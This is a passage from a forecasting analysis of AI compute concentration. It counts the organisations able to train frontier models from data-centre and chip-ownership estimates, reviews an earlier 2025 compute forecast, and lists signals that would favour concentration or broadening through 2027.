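The 3.6 figure assumes that training runs stop getting longer. Epoch AI found that the length of leading developers' runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. Developers should reach that limit around 2027, though they could respond by training on more chips at once.

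Growth may already have slowed more than that. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project's review of its own forecasts, estimates that no leading company had carried out a training run substantially larger than that of GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. It calls this estimate extremely uncertain because developers no longer publish these figures. If the estimate is right, many more organisations could still obtain the required cluster than the fivefold trend implies. But developers kept expanding their total compute even if they stopped enlarging their biggest runs, so a newcomer that could afford one run of that size would still have less compute overall.

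#### Counting the organisations

Epoch AI's records of large data centres allow a more direct count. At the end of 2025, six named users had at least 160,000 H100e at a single site: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. Under the construction plans Epoch AI had collected by mid-2026, only four of them would have more than 800,000 at one site by the end of 2026. Microsoft's largest site would fall slightly short, and Google DeepMind's would reach about 330,000.

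Google is still at the frontier, but it trains across several sites, which a count of single sites misses. The records also cover only 44% of global AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and one planned site in Iowa, with 990,000 H100e, has no named user. The fall from six to four therefore overstates the decline, but the list contains no newcomer of comparable size. The largest Chinese site on the list, Alibaba's at Zhangbei, had 130,000 H100e in January 2026, and Huawei's data centre at Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

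Forecasts that count models reach a similar result if the threshold rises with the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) predicted that 45 to 148 models would exceed $10^{26}$ training operations by the end of 2028, but that the number within a factor of ten of the year's largest model would stay at about 15 a year, and the number within a factor of about three at seven. A count above a fixed threshold mainly reflects the falling cost of training models that were once at the frontier. Models also outnumber developers, because one laboratory can train several in a year.

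### The case for continued concentration

Josh You of Epoch AI, who holds this view most explicitly, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have the revenue to outbid other users and can draw on the rest of the world's compute. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Much of the other compute is under long contracts, but a leading developer can buy other users out, as Anthropic did when it rented all of Colossus 1. Financing is also unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth at the frontier, according to a case study of Anthropic's expansion listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

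More generally, the economists Korinek and Vipra argue, in Akimitsu's summary, that the market for the biggest models tends towards a few firms because large developers benefit from economies of scale and scope in compute, data and talent.

The ownership of new data centres supports You's argument. Several of the largest planned sites belong to companies outside the five hyperscalers, but the users are familiar:

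| Site | Owner | Planned H100e | Named users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | G42 | 2 million by January 2028 | OpenAI |
| Helios, Texas | CoreWeave | 480,000 by January 2028 | Microsoft |
| Sines, Portugal | Nscale | 470,000 by September 2027 | Microsoft |
| Lake Mariner, New York | Fluidstack | 470,000 by March 2027 | Anthropic, G42 |

Spreading compute across more countries doesn't change this picture much. Europe 2031 expects the United States to have a little under 70% of the world's compute in 2031, China about 15%, Europe just over 5% and other countries about 11%. Five per cent of 370 gigawatts is almost ten times the power OpenAI had at the end of 2025, so Europe could hold several frontier clusters. The Portuguese site shows why those clusters wouldn't necessarily add a European developer.

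### The case for broadening

People who describe a broadening market, such as Nvidia's Kress and IDC's Stolarski, are mostly talking about hardware buyers. Anyone who predicts that frontier development will spread must also expect some of those buyers, or their tenants, to catch up with the leaders.

There are good reasons to think a few could. According to Epoch AI, the five hyperscalers' capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they too would need borrowing or savings to keep growing at the same pace, which would shrink one of their main advantages over other buyers. The largest training run may also have stopped growing. A compute threshold is also different from a capability threshold. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) counts the leading Chinese laboratories among developers that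 compete globally with fewer resources. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by only four months in the first half of 2026.

Some newcomers also plan to deploy a great deal of hardware. In March 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up, announced a partnership with Nvidia to deploy at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems. That would be roughly 3 million H100e, more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, concluded that the laboratory's compute in 2028 depended almost entirely on how much of that gigawatt was running by then, and lowered its forecast because start-ups were finding it harder to finance hardware. Discovery Loop, founded in August by Jeff Dean and other prominent AI researchers, rents compute from Google, which is also an investor. The start-up therefore adds a possible frontier developer without adding an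 owner of frontier compute.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many models will be trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. Its median scenario has 11 such models in 2030, its conservative scenario three and its aggressive scenario 56. The historical trend behind the median is weak, and the aggressive scenario requires both a trillion-dollar cluster at the top and investment spread over many developers.

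The case for concentration is stronger through 2027, because the sites that will open by then already have owners and power, and most have tenants. Four to eight organisations will probably be able to train at the frontier at the end of 2027, compared with about six at the end of 2025. The upper end of that range requires one or two start-ups to turn announced partnerships into running clusters. The forecast is much less certain after 2027, because the leaders' compute may by then be growing no faster than the world's supply.

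### How an earlier forecast did

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), an April 2025 supplement to AI 2027, gives detailed predictions of compute shares. Dean expected the leading developers to take a growing share of the world's compute and crowd out smaller owners. The table compares several of the predictions for the end of 2025 with later estimates, nearly all from Epoch AI.

| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
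|---|---|---|
| World stock | 18 million H100e | 20 million |
| Growth of the stock during 2025 | 2.1-fold | about 3-fold |
| Leading developer's share of the stock | 9% | 9%, for OpenAI |
| Meta's holdings | 2.7 million H100e | 2.3 million |
| xAI's additions during 2025 | 1.3 million H100e | Less than its year-end total of 0.6–0.7 million |
| Training run under way | $4 \times 10^{27}$ operations | Largest known is $5 \times 10^{26}$ |

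The forecast of the leading developer's share was very accurate. The forecast of the world total was also close, but partly because two errors cancelled out. Dean put the stock at 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, while Epoch AI's later figures imply a little under 7 million, and the stock grew faster in 2025 than Dean expected. Growth has continued to exceed the forecast since then. Dean forecast 40 million H100e for the end of 2026, and the sales trend points to about 49 million.

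Predictions for individual companies were less reliable. Dean took xAI's announced spending of about $30 billion at face value and expected the company to add about twice as much compute in 2025 as it turned out to have in total at the end of the year. Some of the gap may be chips that xAI had bought but not yet switched on. The forecast for the largest training run was too high by a factor of eight, unless a larger run has stayed secret. AI Futures Project similarly graded compute growth as mostly on pace with its own forecast, except possibly for the largest run.

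Dean's ownership forecast runs to the end of 2027, so it is too early to grade. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have a combined 63% share in the forecast, and xAI has 9%. The share held by the rest of the United States, including Oracle and CoreWeave, is forecast to fall from 18% to 9%. That drop looks doubtful given Oracle's rapid expansion and the surge in Nvidia's sales outside its Hyperscale category.

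Dean's record suggests giving more weight to trends in totals than to announced plans, and treating the size of the largest training run as the least certain part of any forecast.

### Signals that would change the forecast

Most of the thresholds below come from the formulas above, with the central case for everything else.

| Signal | Latest value | Points to concentration | Points to broadening |
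|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, over two quarters | 56% | Above 65% | Below 45% |
| Hyperscalers' share of chips from other makers | About 80%, assumed | Above 95% | Below 50% |
| Yearly growth in hyperscalers' capital spending | About 70% | Above 90% | Below 30% |
| Yearly growth in compute at Anthropic and OpenAI | About 4-fold and 3-fold | Both above 2.5-fold | Both below 2.5-fold |
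| Largest known training run by mid-2027 | $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations | Above $4 \times 10^{27}$ | Below $4 \times 10^{27}$ |
| Newcomers with 2 million H100e for their own models by the end of 2027 | None known | None | Three or more |

If Hyperscale made up 65% of Nvidia's sales, the five companies' share of the world stock would stay at 71%. If it made up 45%, their share would fall to about 64% within a year. If outsiders took half of all custom and other non-Nvidia chips, the five companies' share would fall to about 60%.

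The capital-spending thresholds assume that a dollar buys about 30% more compute each year. At that rate, 90% growth in spending would keep compute purchases in line with the 2.5-fold growth in world chip sales, while 30% growth would leave them far behind. A sharp cut in spending would not necessarily help newcomers, because many neoclouds depend on contracts with the companies making the cut.

The threshold for the training run assumes that training compute grows 2.8-fold a year from Grok 4 until mid-2027. Developers rarely disclose training compute, so finding no run above that level would be weaker evidence than finding one. A frontier run would need two million H100e at the end of 2027 if the required cluster grew 3.6-fold a year. Supplying that much compute with Vera Rubin racks would take roughly 600 to 700 megawatts. Utility connections and satellite images of cooling equipment could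 reveal a site of that size months before it opens.

Epoch AI's next ownership estimate will be the first test of these scenarios, which all put the hyperscaler share at the end of 2026 between 61% and 73%. If the estimate for that date falls outside this range, the first assumption to re-examine would be who receives the custom chips.
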